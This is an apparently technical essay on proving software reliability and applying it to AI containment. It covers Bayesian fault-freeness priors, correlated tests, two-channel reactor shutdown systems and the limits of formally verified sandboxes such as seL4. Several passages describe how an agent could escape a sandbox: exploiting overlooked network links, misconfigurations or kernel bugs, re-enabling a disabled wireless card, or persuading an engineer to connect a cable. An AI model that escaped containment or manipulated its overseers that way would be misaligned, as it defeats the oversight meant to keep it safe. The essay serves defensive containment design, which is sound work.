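If u is close to 0, the first period would almost certainly have exposed any fault. If u is close to 1, a fault is unlikely to cause a failure in the second period either. The chance of another clean period is therefore lowest at a value of u in between. For q = 0.5, the minimum is 83%, at u ≈ 0.41. For q = 0.9, the minimum is 97%.

The observer in the flight-software case, who treated every failure rate as equally plausible, could give a system only a 50% chance of running without failure for as long again as it already had, and a 9% chance for a period ten times as long. An observer who starts with a 50% belief that the system is fault-free can give it at least about a 60% chance for that longer period. As the forecast extends further, this lower bound falls towards q, the initial belief that the system is fault-free.

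A second advantage is that fault-freeness does not depend on how often each kind of demand occurs. A pfd measured in one plant may not hold in another, but a fault-free system remains fault-free as long as the possible demands and the required responses stay the same. This matters for AI containment because an agent that tries one route after another does not produce a random sample of demands. If a network barrier has a gap that random traffic would find once in 10,000 attempts, an agent looking for a way out might find it much sooner, but a barrier with no gap would hold against both.

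### When further clean tests become useless

The results so far assume that demands are independent. Salako and Zhao dropped this assumption by adding a second unknown alongside the pfd, the probability that one failure is followed by another. If that probability is higher than the pfd, failures cluster, and so do successes. In the extreme case, every demand has the same result as the first. A system with a pfd of 1 in 1,000 then has a 99.9% chance of passing any number of tests, because it passes them all if it passes the first, and the later tests add no evidence.

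An assessor may think this unlikely without being able to rule it out. Let d be the probability that results cluster. For a system that might be fault-free, the worst case assigns d to a system just worse than y whose results all repeat the first. Confidence in the claim becomes

q / (q + d(1 − y) + (1 − q − d)(1 − y)^n).

The last term shrinks as clean demands accumulate, but the middle term does not, so confidence cannot rise above q / (q + d(1 − y)), or roughly q / (q + d). For the earlier claim of 1 in 1,000 with 4,600 clean demands, a 5% doubt about independence lowers confidence from 99% to 90% when q is 0.5. The same doubt lowers confidence much more, from 92% to 63%, when the case for fault-freeness is weaker and q is 0.1.

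*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) applies this ceiling to a reactor protection system that an assessor believes has a 70% chance of being fault-free. The assessor wants to show that the system's probability of failure on demand is at most 1 in 10,000. Confidence in that claim approaches certainty if the tests are independent, but if the assessor doubts their independence, it stops at the following levels.

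| Probability that results cluster | Highest possible confidence |
|---|---|
| 0% | 100% |
| 1% | 99% |
| 5% | 93% |
| 10% | 88% |
| 30% | 70% |

In the last row, all the probability not assigned to fault-freeness goes to clustering. The tests are then useless from the start, because a clean record is almost equally likely under both explanations. The assessor can get beyond 99% confidence at all only if their doubt about independence is below about 0.7%. Under worst-case assumptions, EDF's 50,000 tests could provide the intended 99% only if the doubt were that small or the initial belief in fault-freeness were higher.

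Clean tests can even reduce confidence if the assessor believes that the pfd is very small but can't claim that it might be zero. Suppose the assessor is 75% sure that the pfd is at most 1 in 100,000, has a 5% doubt about independence, and wants to claim that it is at most 1 in 10,000. Worst-case confidence in that claim peaks at about 90% after some 35,000 clean demands, then falls to 9% after 500,000. It falls because a system with a pfd of 1 in 100,000 would have less than a 1% chance of passing 500,000 independent tests, while the clustered system would almost certainly pass, so such a long clean record favors the clustered system.

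Salako and Zhao found the same pattern for three hypothetical assessors who used smooth priors and were initially 60%, 63% and 83% sure of the claim. When the assessors allowed a 5% chance that results cluster, each one's confidence rose to a maximum and then fell towards zero. Allowing for the possibility that a failure makes the next one less likely had no visible effect on their confidence when the record was clean.

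Familiar mistakes have the same effect as perfect clustering. The tests may all be easy, or the program that checks the results may miss every failure. Many AI agent runs on one network configuration also come close to perfect clustering, and agents that act together would be another reason for doubt. More runs of the same kind cannot resolve any of these problems. The assessor has to examine the test set-up, for example by checking that it includes difficult demands and by planting known failures to see whether the program reports them.

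A few real failures can help, because when some tests fail and many others succeed, the results cannot all have repeated the first. If the assessor's other prior beliefs are strong enough, further successes can then raise confidence towards certainty, although it takes far more of them.

### Records that include failures

Engineers who test protection software usually stop at the first failure, repair the fault and start the count of tests again. *Black Box Testing for Functional Safety* (Kuball, 2024) describes an example from EDF Energy's nuclear business. A device had to raise an alarm when measured strain changed by more than 60 units in seven seconds. In more than 3,000 randomised tests, it missed some changes that were just large enough to require an alarm. An undocumented feature had rounded the time setting down to a multiple of five seconds. The testers changed the configuration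 and ran a fresh set of tests without a failure.

Restarting the count means treating the repaired device as a new system with no history. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, cite earlier work showing that it is more cautious to keep the failure in the record and assume that the repair changed nothing. They extended CBI to such records. The assessor divides the possible pfds into several ranges and assigns each a probability, and the calculation finds the worst prior consistent with those probabilities.

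In one of their examples, the aim is a 99% chance that the software will handle its next 46 demands. They compared an assessor who uses a full uniform prior with a CBI assessor who accepts only three of the probabilities which that prior implies: the probability that the pfd is at most 1 in 1,000,000, that it is between 1 in 1,000,000 and 1 in 10,000, and that it is above 1 in 10,000.

| Failures in the record | Total demands needed, uniform prior | Total demands needed, CBI |
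|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,602 | 46,861 |
| 1 | 9,229 | 52,320 |
| 2 | 13,855 | 75,760 |
| 5 | 27,734 | 147,800 |

With no failures, the CBI assessor needs ten times as many demands as the assessor with the uniform prior, although both start with the same probabilities for the three ranges. The difference shows how much the exact shape of the uniform prior contributed.

If an assessor's only prior belief is the probability q that the system is fault-free, one failure makes the claim unreachable. The failure proves that the system has a fault, so q drops to zero. The worst case is then a system that fails almost every time, and no number of later successes can change that result. The assessor can still reach the claim after a failure only if they had also given some prior probability to a pfd above zero but low enough for the claim. In the example above, that means a pfd below about 1 in 4,600.

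Strigini and Povyakalo defended this fragility, arguing that when a product reputed to be free of design faults fails, its owner normally takes it out of service until someone has found the cause. The owner then needs a new argument because the old one no longer holds.

### Where the starting belief comes from

With this method, an assessor has to justify one number, q, instead of a whole curve, but q still needs evidence. Bishop and colleagues thought it easier to defend than a belief in a tiny pfd. An assessor can argue that a system's developers may have got it completely right because its function and design are simple and mathematical checks found no errors. Someone who thinks a system is too complex to be correct has much less evidence for estimating that it fails once in 100,000 demands.

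Strigini and Povyakalo suggested two ways to estimate q. One is to count how many earlier products, built by the same organisation using the same process, turned out to have no faults. The other is to estimate how many faults remain, using the number that such a product usually contains before verification and the share that verification usually catches. For example, if products enter a final check with an average of 0.5 faults, and the check typically catches 80% of them, an average of 0.1 faults remain. If faults occur independently, the chance that a product has none is about 90%.

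Both depend on knowing whether earlier products had faults. Nobody can be sure of this, because a product that has run for years without failing might still contain a rare fault. Strigini and Povyakalo therefore replaced "no faults" with "a pfd so small that it hardly matters" and ran the worst-case calculation from that assumption. This deals with uncertainty about the old products, but whether the new one resembles them remains a matter of judgement. The substitution also weakens the protection against dependent tests, since a very small pfd, unlike zero, eventually becomes an implausible explanation for a long clean record.

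There is little evidence on how well development standards predict fault-freeness. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, proposed to test the connection by experiment. They noted that good safety-critical software should reveal no faults in final checks and no failures in use, which leaves little to measure. Strigini and Povyakalo acknowledged that the necessary data was not widely available, and expected their method to be used first in organisations with good internal records. Until more data exists, a q of 10% or 50% is an informed opinion, so an assessor should report results for several values.

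The estimate must also cover the system as installed. In two of the three statistical testing projects that Kuball describes, those for the strain alarm and a controller for releasing steam pressure, the tests exposed a configuration problem. A mathematical check of the device's code alone could not have shown that the settings were right for the plant. For an AI test environment, q is the probability that the environment, as actually set up, has no path to the outside. An inspection of the live network can support a high value of q, but the exercises behind Anthropic's incidents showed that a design document or an instruction to the model cannot.

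### Whether the worst case is too pessimistic

CBI may be so cautious that it rejects systems that are safe enough. Strigini and Povyakalo noted that this caution prevents dangerous errors but can make a prediction useless. As a result, a plant may keep an older, less safe protection system, or a laboratory may give up a useful test because its clean record can never give the required confidence.

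The objection is most convincing when the claim is that the system has no faults at all. Zhao and colleagues considered an assessor who gives a system a 50% chance of being fault-free and a 5% chance of having a pfd above 1 in 1,000. In the worst case, even an infinite number of demands without a failure raises the chance that the system is fault-free only to 53%, because the assessor has not ruled out a fault so rare that no test would ever trigger it. Zhao and colleagues agreed that this result was too pessimistic to be useful.

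Their answer was to exclude, before seeing the test results, priors that no reasonable assessor would hold. Few people believe, for instance, that a faulty system has a 90% chance of having one exact pfd that is almost too small to detect. When they allowed only smooth, single-peaked curves from a standard family, 10,000 clean demands raised the probability of fault-freeness from 50% to 84%, and 100,000 raised it to 98%. This is an improvement, but it again relies on a convenient family of curves, which they chose only as an illustration. An assessor who uses it should be able to explain why those curves are reasonable for the system.

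A claim that the probability of failure on demand (pfd) is below 1 in 1,000 is easier to support than a claim of perfection. A fault that almost never causes a failure doesn't undermine it, because the pfd is below the bound with or without that fault. This is why 4,600 demands without a failure can raise the same 50% belief to 99% confidence in the bound but can't establish perfection.

Salako and Muhammad replied more directly to the objection, which is that people tend to feel a calculation must be wrong if it gives zero confidence after a long and mostly successful record. They argued that the worst-case prior is consistent with every belief the assessor was willing to state, so an assessor who rejects it must know something else about the system. If the assessor states that knowledge as a further belief and supports it with evidence, the result becomes less pessimistic. An assessor who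 has no such knowledge has no basis for the more optimistic answer.

This reply justifies using CBI as a check on a decision. If the claim passes in the worst case, its passing doesn't depend on the choice of prior. If it fails, comparing the result with that of a full prior shows how much the approval would depend on the prior's shape. The reply doesn't justify using the worst case as an estimate of the actual risk. The worst-case figure rises with every gap in the evidence, so a regulator comparing two protection systems by that figure could easily prefer the one with more documentation to the one that fails less often. To choose between them, the regulator needs a best estimate for each system alongside the worst case.

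## Two-channel shutdown systems

The regulators could accept a pfd of 1 in 1,000 for the software at Sizewell B partly because the plant has a second protection system. Either system can shut the reactor down by itself, so both must fail on the same demand before the reactor is in danger. Engineers call this a one-out-of-two arrangement and call each system a channel.

The primary system at Sizewell B, channel A, has about 100,000 lines of code, some of which tests the channel's hardware and manages its spare components. Nobody could plausibly claim that so much code is free of faults, but testers could measure how often it fails. The secondary system, channel B, is hard-wired and does much less, so it may have no faults at all. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) shows how to combine a failure rate for A with a probability that B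 is perfect, meaning that it has no faults that could cause a critical failure. A perfect channel may still depart from its detailed specification in ways that do not affect safety.

### Why engineers cannot multiply two failure rates

Suppose both channels were complex and each failed on 1 in 1,000 demands. Multiplying the two rates would give a pfd of one in a million for the whole system, but only if the channels failed independently. The flight-software experiments showed that separately written programs tend to fail on the same hard inputs. The correct expression has a second term:

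P(both fail) = pfd_A × pfd_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

Here θ_A and θ_B are the probabilities that channels A and B fail on a particular demand, and both are higher for hard demands. The covariance measures how much the same demands are hard for both channels. In the earlier example of hard and easy inputs, the product of the two failure rates is 1 in a million and the covariance is 99 in a million, so multiplying the rates leaves out 99% of the risk that both channels fail.

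An assessor would therefore need to know the covariance. In *Conservative reasoning about the probability of failure on demand*, Littlewood and Povyakalo (2013) thought that assessing this dependence directly was as hard as measuring the pfd of the whole system.

### Multiplying a failure rate by a chance of imperfection

Littlewood and Rushby avoided the covariance by instead using p_B, the probability that B is imperfect. Let p_A be A's pfd.

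The system fails on a demand only if channels A and B both fail, and B can fail only if it is imperfect. The chance of a system failure is therefore no greater than the chance that A fails on the demand and B is imperfect. The two chances would be equal if an imperfect B failed every time A did, but it would probably handle some of those demands, so the bound is pessimistic.

A's failure on one demand also gives no information about whether B has a fault, provided p_A and p_B are known. Whether A fails depends on which demand occurs, but B either has a fault or does not, whatever the demand. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2017), in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand*, compare this to drawing balls from two urns. One urn contains every possible demand, with black balls for those on which A fails. The other contains every program that B's development process might have produced,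 with black balls for the bad ones. A black ball from the first urn does not make a black ball from the second any more likely. The two probabilities can therefore be multiplied:

P(system fails) ≤ p_A × p_B.

If channel A has a probability of failure on demand (pfd) of 0.001 and there is a 5% chance that channel B is imperfect, the system's pfd is at most 0.00005, or 1 in 20,000. Supporting that figure at 99% confidence by testing the whole system would take about 92,000 demands without a failure. Testing A to 1 in 1,000 at the same confidence takes about 4,600, and the remaining factor of 20 comes from the argument that B is probably perfect.

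The pfd of 1 in 20,000 is an average over two possibilities. In the worst case, there is a 5% chance that the two-channel system fails on 1 in 1,000 demands and a 95% chance that it never fails. Its chance of failing at least once is therefore at most 5%, however many demands it faces. A system known to have a pfd of 1 in 20,000 would have a 39% chance of failing at least once in 10,000 demands.

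If B is known to have a fault, even one that makes it fail only once in a million demands, p_B is 1 and the bound is no better than A's own pfd. The theorem also doesn't help when both channels are too complex to be perfect, which Littlewood and Povyakalo said was true of many systems, including some for control and guidance. Adding a second channel makes mistaken shutdowns of a healthy reactor more likely, because either channel can cause one.

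### Doubts that A and B share

In practice, the assessor has to estimate both p_A and p_B, and the two estimates may be linked. If A fails during testing, for example, the assessor may suspect that its designers misunderstood what the plant needed. B's designers probably worked from the same description of the plant, so the failure also casts doubt on B.

Suppose there is a 5% chance that both teams misread the same requirement. If they did, B is certainly imperfect and A fails on 1 in 50 demands; otherwise, neither channel ever fails. On average, A's pfd is 1 in 1,000 and B's chance of imperfection is 5%, as before. But if B fails whenever A does, the chance of a system failure on a given demand is 5% of 1 in 50, or 1 in 1,000. This is the same as for A alone, and twenty times the figure from multiplying the averages.

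Littlewood and Rushby argued that such links come only from something common to both channels, such as a shared mechanism or a misunderstood requirement. They proposed giving this possibility a probability of its own, C, and assuming that the system always fails if it is true. The bound becomes

C + (1 − C) × P_A × P_B,

where P_A and P_B are the assessor's average estimates for the two channels when there is no common fault. They suggested 1 in 100,000 as a plausible value for C, which matches a recommended limit on claims about common-cause faults in British civil nuclear systems. With the earlier figures for A and B, the system's pfd is then at most about 1 in 17,000.

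C soon becomes the main limit as the channels improve. If P_A and P_B were both 1 in 10,000, their product would be 1 in 100 million, but the bound would still be about 1 in 100,000. The method is also useless if C is large. In the misread-requirement example, C would be 5%, which gives a worse bound than A's pfd alone.

Littlewood and Povyakalo found a way to do without C. The assessor states a claim about each channel and how much they doubt it, then multiplies the claims and adds the doubts. Suppose the assessor is 99% confident that A's pfd is below 1 in 1,000, and 95% confident that B's development process produces an imperfect system less than 5% of the time. The doubts add to 6%, so the assessor can be at least 94% confident that the system's pfd is below 1 in 20,000. This holds however strongly the two doubts are correlated. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues build on this result in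 *Conservative Claims for the Probability of Perfection of a Software-based System* (2018) because it lets an assessor consider A and B separately.

If a safety case needs an average chance of failure instead of confidence in a bound, the doubts matter much more, as they did in the reactor case. With the same beliefs, Littlewood and Povyakalo's worst-case average is about 1 in 100, roughly the smaller of the two doubts. This worst case assumes that when the claim about A is wrong, A always fails and B is certainly imperfect. If the assessor is certain that A's pfd is no worse than 1 in 100 and that B's chance of imperfection is no more than 50%, the average falls to about 1 in 8,500. Establishing a firm limit on how bad each channel could be may therefore be more useful than refining the main claims.

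Littlewood and Rushby described an incident in which a shared mechanism disabled a backup. In February 2005, an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London lost power in two engines because the tanks feeding them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Two computers controlled the pumps that moved fuel between tanks. The aircraft used whichever computer it rated as healthier, but a fault stopped that computer's commands from reaching the pumps. A separate device monitored fuel levels, but the warning system discarded its alarms unless both fuel computers had failed. The same flawed health test therefore disabled both fuel control and the warning.

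A backup can also do harm while working as designed. In 1997, a monitor on an Airbus A300 detected a roll rate above 40 degrees per second during a series of stalls. Its designers had considered such a rate implausible, so the monitor treated the reading, which was correct, as a sign of faulty equipment and triggered a reset that temporarily blanked the pilots' main instruments. Littlewood and Rushby concluded that there is little point in demanding a perfect monitor if it checks a poor indicator of danger.

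### How slowly clean operation makes perfection more likely

Under worst-case assumptions, a clean record does little for a belief in perfection, as the reactor case showed, and the same limit applies to B. In another example from Zhao and colleagues, the assessor starts with a 90% belief that B is perfect and a 5% belief that its pfd is above 1 in 1,000. The remaining 5% covers rarer faults. If θ is the belief in perfection, x the belief that the pfd is above y, and n the number of clean demands, the worst-case probability of perfection is

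θ / (1 − x + x(1 − y)^n).

As n grows, the last term goes to zero and the probability approaches θ / (1 − x), or about 94.7% here. The table compares this worst case with the smooth, single-peaked priors from the reactor case. It also gives the resulting bound for the whole system if A's pfd is 1 in 1,000.

| Clean demands on B | Chance B is imperfect, worst case | Bound on system pfd | Chance B is imperfect, smooth prior | Bound on system pfd |
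|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 1 in 10,000 | 10% | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 7.1% | 1 in 14,000 | 4.3% | 1 in 23,000 |
| 10,000 | 5.3% | 1 in 19,000 | 0.7% | 1 in 140,000 |
| 100,000 | 5.3% | 1 in 19,000 | 0.08% | 1 in 1.3 million |

In the worst case, failure-free operation, however long, less than doubles the strength of the claim about the system. With the smooth prior, 100,000 demands without a failure strengthen the claim more than a hundredfold.

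The faults that keep the worst-case figure at 5.3% are so rare that they hardly affect safety. The 2017 paper by Zhao and colleagues therefore built on Strigini and Povyakalo's substitute for perfection. It called a channel "quasi-perfect" if its pfd is below some very small number ε. If p_B is now the chance that B falls short of this standard, the bound becomes

P(system fails) ≤ ε(1 − p_B) + p_A × p_B.

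They suggested that an ε of about 1 in 10,000 might suit a reactor protection system that expects 100 demands in its lifetime, since it would then have a 99% chance of never failing. That value is too large to be much use in a two-channel system. With a p_A of 0.001 and a p_B of 5%, the new first term is almost twice the second, and the bound weakens from 1 in 20,000 to about 1 in 6,900. An ε of one in a million would restore the bound, but supporting a pfd that small by testing would take millions of demands without a failure. The strongest evidence about B therefore has to come from its design or, as in the 2018 paper, from the records of earlier systems built in the same way.

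Records in which one channel fails and the other works are harder to interpret. *Conservative reliability assessment of a 2-channel software system* (Popov, 2021) shows that the theorem's pessimistic assumption can then produce results that are far too optimistic. The assumption is that an imperfect B always fails when A does, so a single demand on which A fails and B works proves that B is perfect. In Popov's example, an assessor gives B a 50% chance of being perfect and then observes 5,000 demands, with one failure of A and none of B. The calculated probability that the system will never fail is then 100%.

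A single failure of B has the opposite effect because it proves that B is imperfect, so the bound reverts to A's pfd. But if the assessor records only whether the whole system failed, a demand on which only B failed counts as a success and raises confidence in the system. Assessors should therefore record each channel's results separately. They can still use the pessimistic assumption to set a bound, but should not use it to draw conclusions about B from A's failures.

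### Arguments with two legs

An assessor can also combine different kinds of evidence about a single system. A two-legged argument might support a claim about the system's probability of failure on demand with both statistical testing and verification, which checks the software against its specification. Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The use of multilegged arguments to increase confidence in safety claims*, compared such arguments to two-channel systems and analysed an idealised example. They found that adding a verification leg to a testing leg could reduce the doubt about a claim to a third, but that a second leg could also lower confidence even when all its evidence supported the claim.

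A simple example shows how both results can arise. Suppose 100 systems have passed the same tests, but only 90 meet the claimed pfd. If verification passes all 90 good systems and misses the faults in 3 of the 10 bad ones, then 3 of the 93 systems that pass both testing and verification are bad. The chance that a system is bad therefore falls from 10% after testing alone to about 3% after both.

Now suppose the 10 bad systems passed their tests because their specification omitted a dangerous situation. The program checking the test results used that specification, so it did not flag the failures. All 10 also pass verification against the same specification. Only 72 of the 90 good systems pass, because their complete specifications are harder to verify and the other 18 attempts run out of time. Of the 82 systems that pass, 10 are bad, so passing verification raises the doubt from 10% to 12%.

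A second leg helps only if its result is more likely when the claim is true than when it is false. An assessor can improve the odds by having different people write the specification for the proof and the program that checks the tests. (How often a proof itself turns out to be wrong is a separate question, which the next case examines.)

### A sandbox with no network connection

The same reasoning can apply to AI containment. Suppose a laboratory runs agents in a software sandbox, with a monitor that stops a run if the agent tries to get out. The sandbox and monitor together form channel A. Channel B is the absence of any cable, wireless card or other physical link between the computers and an outside network. A demand is an attempt by an agent to reach that network.

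If channel A blocks all of 4,600 representative test attempts, the laboratory can be 99% confident that A's probability of failure on demand is below 1 in 1,000. Suppose there is also a 5% chance that an inspection of the computers missed a connection. If both figures are treated as known, an attempt has at most a 1 in 20,000 chance of succeeding.

However, an agent's attempts are not random, and a weakness that testers encountered once in 1,000 attempts might work for the agent every time. If we cautiously assume that A will eventually fail, the agent has a 5% chance of getting out at some point. That figure holds for any number of attempts and any level of skill, as long as B stays as the inspectors found it. The laboratory should rely on the lower figure only if its testers are at least as good as the agent at finding gaps.

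B must also block every route that the claim covers. For example, a missing network cable does not stop an engineer from copying an agent's program onto a connected computer. This may not matter if the laboratory claims only that no agent reached the internet directly, but if it claims that no agent affected anything outside, it needs another barrier for the files that people carry out.

The connection must be absent, not just blocked by software. A firewall and a second AI model that watches the first are both too complex to support a strong claim of perfection. Adding either one to the sandbox may well make it safer, but the laboratory cannot simply multiply the two failure rates. The laboratory must also check that the connection is absent, because in Anthropic's 2026 incidents people believed the environments had no internet access when they did.

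The 5% applies to each environment, not to each run, so a thousand runs on the same computers share a single 5% chance of an overlooked connection because they all depend on the same B. If the laboratory builds 20 environments, each with an independent 5% chance, the chance that at least one has an overlooked connection is about 64%. The inspection also becomes out of date if anyone later plugs in a cable or replaces a part.

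The theorem also requires that a failure of A does not change B. Dangerous pressure in a reactor does not alter the secondary system, but an agent that has escaped its sandbox might switch on a disabled wireless card or persuade an engineer to connect a cable. Removing the card prevents the agent from using it, and requiring at least two people to connect the computers makes persuasion harder. The laboratory should also have different people set up the sandbox and inspect the hardware, and include a value for C to cover mistakes that could affect both A and B.

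If an agent breaks out of the sandbox and finds no connection, the laboratory should record a failure of A even though containment held. As Popov's result shows, the laboratory should not conclude that B is perfect. The agent may have tried only one of several possible routes.

Some tasks need live internet access, so they cannot have this kind of channel B. For those tasks, the laboratory must rely on software barriers and the failure rates it can establish by testing those barriers together.

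## Verified software and the chance that the argument is wrong

If a software barrier is small enough, engineers can prove that it is correct. In formal verification, they write a specification of exactly what the program should do and prove that the code meets it for every possible input. A computer checks each step. Such a proof can support a much higher probability of perfection than testing can, because it also covers inputs that no tester thought of. But the proof applies to a mathematical model of the barrier, which may differ from the real barrier that the agent faces.

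### What engineers have proved about seL4

seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls which programs can use which memory and devices. The seL4 project has proved that the kernel's C code does exactly what its specification describes and nothing else. For some processors, it has also proved that the machine code matches the C code. Further proofs show that a program running on the kernel can't change another program's data, block its access to resources or learn its secrets without authorisation. An untrusted program can therefore share a computer with a critical one.

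The proofs apply only to certain configurations, and only if the system is set up properly. If engineers give two programs write access to each other's memory, the kernel will correctly let each overwrite the other. A verified kernel would not have prevented Anthropic's incidents if its settings had allowed the internet connection. The project has a verified tool that sets up some systems from a written description, but someone still has to write that description correctly.

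seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what else must be true. The hardware has to behave as modelled. About 340 lines of assembly code on Arm processors and 1,200 lines of start-up code have to be correct. Devices that can write directly to memory must not overwrite the kernel. The secrecy proof leaves out timing, so a program might still infer another's secrets from how long operations take. Sison, in *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification*, describes an effort to prove that such leaks are absent, which in turn relies on a new contract about how the hardware behaves. The list was once longer. Klein (2009), presenting the original proof, also had to assume that the compiler was correct, which is no longer necessary where a proof covers the machine code.

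Since completing the main proof in 2009, the seL4 project has recorded no case of verified code departing from its specification. Over the same period, it found small defects in every class of unverified code. According to the release notes for version 14, a critical defect in one unverified configuration broke the isolation between programs and could crash the whole system. In 2026 Anthropic reported several security issues to the project, and the notes for version 17 say the audit strengthened the parts of the kernel that the proofs do not cover. Verified and unverified code have had the same users for years, so the difference is good evidence that the proofs work, although testers concentrate on the unverified parts.

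### A containment proof that ignores the agent's intentions

In *Containment Verification*, Moon and Varshney (2026) applied formal verification to an agentic framework, the software that carries out the actions an AI model chooses. They used a small framework called PocketFlow, whose interface allows four kinds of action. Their policy lets the agent read files only inside one folder, use only tools on an approved list, and take only a limited number of steps.

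The proof represents the AI as a procedure that can return any action the interface allows, and includes nothing about its training, goals or skill. The policy is a condition relating the framework's current state, the action the AI chooses, the resulting effect on the outside world and the framework's next state. It must hold at every step for every possible sequence of actions. Moon and Varshney first proved that it does for a simple, abstract model of the framework. They then proved that a detailed model starts in a matching state, and that each of its steps matches a step of the abstract model. By induction, the detailed model can never produce an effect that the policy forbids.

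An AI trying to escape can only choose a sequence of actions, and the proof covers every sequence. The proof therefore holds even though the AI's attempts are not a random sample of demands, and a more capable AI has no advantage at this boundary.

The guarantee requires what Moon and Varshney call effect exclusivity, meaning that everything the agent does to the outside world passes through the verified interface. This depends on the sandbox, operating system and hardware, which engineers audit but the proof does not cover. Moon and Varshney cite a Linux kernel flaw that could give an attacker extra privileges and went unnoticed for almost a decade. *Airlock* (2026) reports that agents have already used misconfigurations and software bugs to escape containers and virtual machines, two common kinds of sandbox. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) offers a different proof-based guarantee, but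 it also assumes that an agent can act only through approved requests. It normally ensures this with a sandbox that has almost no network access.

The guarantee also weakens as the interface allows more actions. If the agent may run any command, the proof places no useful limit on what the command does. An agent that has to break into a server during a security exercise probably needs that freedom, so this kind of proof suits narrow jobs better. The proof also does not cover what an agent writes, such as a message that persuades an engineer to open a connection.

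Engineers can extend proofs to the lower layers, but this takes considerable work. Saidi's *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* describes a verified component that keeps customers' virtual machines apart on Amazon's cloud computers. The component became generally available on one type of machine in 2026. Chong, Dockins and colleagues report that its models and proofs total about 330,000 lines. These cover the core operations for starting, running and stopping a virtual machine, but not yet the management of some attached devices, and they still assume that the compiler and hardware are correct.

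### Where verified systems went wrong

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) reports 16 bugs in three research systems that keep data consistent across several computers. The search took more than eight months.

| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code linking the verified part to the network and disk | 11 | A server treated a partly received request as complete and crashed |
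| Specification | 2 | The specification allowed a server to carry out one request twice |
| Verification tools | 3 | If the prover crashed, a tool reported that any program was correct |
| Proved protocols | 0 | |

One of the 11 was a crash in code generated from the verified source. The proof did not cover the code's memory use.

The proved protocols are the rules that keep the computers consistent, and programmers often get them wrong. A single year of reports on four widely used unverified systems included 12 confirmed protocol bugs. Fonseca and colleagues warned against comparing bug totals between the verified and unverified systems, because the unverified ones were larger and had far more users. Still, a deliberate search found no protocol bugs in the verified systems, which suggests that the proofs prevented them.

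More recent studies have found the same concentration of bugs outside the proofs, along with more errors in the specifications. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) reported 13 vulnerabilities in two cryptographic libraries. Nine were in unverified code, but four were in the verified specifications and proofs, including a false proof about how the software converts data into bytes. Bhargavan, who helps develop one of these libraries, had written in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (2026) that nobody had found a bug in its verified code. He wrote this in February, four months before the latest version of Kobeissi's paper. An older library he worked on had two specification bugs in nine years. Users found bugs more often in its 1,800 lines of unverified connecting code than in the 135,000 lines generated from verified source.

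kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes 105 million automated tests of a verified compression program, run by an AI agent. The agent found no memory faults in the verified code. It did find one in the software that every program written in the same proof language relies on, and a way to crash a file reader that nobody had verified.

Specification errors are particularly dangerous because the proof can't reveal them. *After Cheap Discovery* (2026) points out that if a specification puts the boundary between trusted and untrusted parts in the wrong place, a proof will confirm code with the same mistake. Specification errors are also common. *Vero* (2026), a benchmark made from 43 formally verified software projects, reports 38 specification defects in nine of those projects.

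Moon and Varshney found a subtler version when they had AI models write the formal specifications. In one trial, the safety condition referred to a part of the record that the generated model never filled in. The condition was true because there was nothing to check, just as it is true that every visitor listed in an empty visitors' book has a valid pass. The specification passed all three of their quality checks, and the proof succeeded.

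### The collider argument

In the 2000s, some people worried that particle colliders could destroy the Earth, for example by creating a black hole or a clump of "strange matter" that converts ordinary matter into more of itself. A 1999 analysis put the risk from strange matter at the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider below two in a billion per year. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) argued that such a figure is the chance of disaster assuming the argument behind it is sound. An estimate of the actual chance must also account for the possibility that the argument may be flawed.

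Let X be the disaster and A the statement that the argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

Suppose a safety case puts the chance of a containment failure at one in a billion per run. Suppose also that there is a 0.1% chance that the argument has a serious flaw, and that a failure has a 1% chance of occurring in each run if it does. The chance of a failure in one run is

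0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.01 × 0.001 ≈ 0.00001,

or about 1 in 100,000. This is 10,000 times the claimed figure. As in the reactor case, almost all of the risk comes from the doubt, so halving the chance of a flaw would halve it.

*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) gives an extreme example. The physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ for a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider. Nobody could be that sure that a long physical argument contains no mistake, so the number is almost useless as an estimate of the total risk.

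The risk grows more slowly than the number of runs because they all depend on the same argument. If the argument has a flaw and each run then has an independent 1% chance of failure, 1,000 runs will almost certainly include a failure. The chance of at least one failure in 1,000 runs is about the same as the chance of a flaw, 1 in 1,000. That is only 100 times the chance for a single run, but still far above the 1 in a million that the safety case implies. An agent that searches for the flaw might find it on the first run, in which case the chance of failure on that run is already 1 in 1,000.

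The 1999 collider analysis turned out to have a flaw. Its argument was that cosmic rays cause similar collisions in space, and that if these often made dangerous strange matter, astronomers would see more exploding stars. In 2005, when the collider had been running for five years, Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out that this kind of argument does not account for a selection effect. People can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, so its survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Their corrected analysis put the risk below one in a trillion per year, so the flaw had not made the collider dangerous. This is why the formula includes the chance of disaster given a flaw, instead of treating a flawed argument as a disaster.

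Ord and colleagues distinguished errors of theory, model and calculation. A computer-checked proof removes most errors of calculation, but an unmodelled device or a wrong specification is an error in the model. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the physics but left the contribution of lithium-7 out of their model. The yield was 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8, and checking the arithmetic would not have prevented the mistake.

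They recommended adding arguments that do not share the same weaknesses. The safety analysis for the Large Hadron Collider did this by arguing that any black hole would quickly decay, and that even if this were wrong, the survival of very dense stars would rule out the kind that could consume the Earth quickly. For an AI test environment, physically removing the network connection could support a software proof in the same way, provided both do not depend on the same mistaken description.

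### Whether the numbers are only guesses

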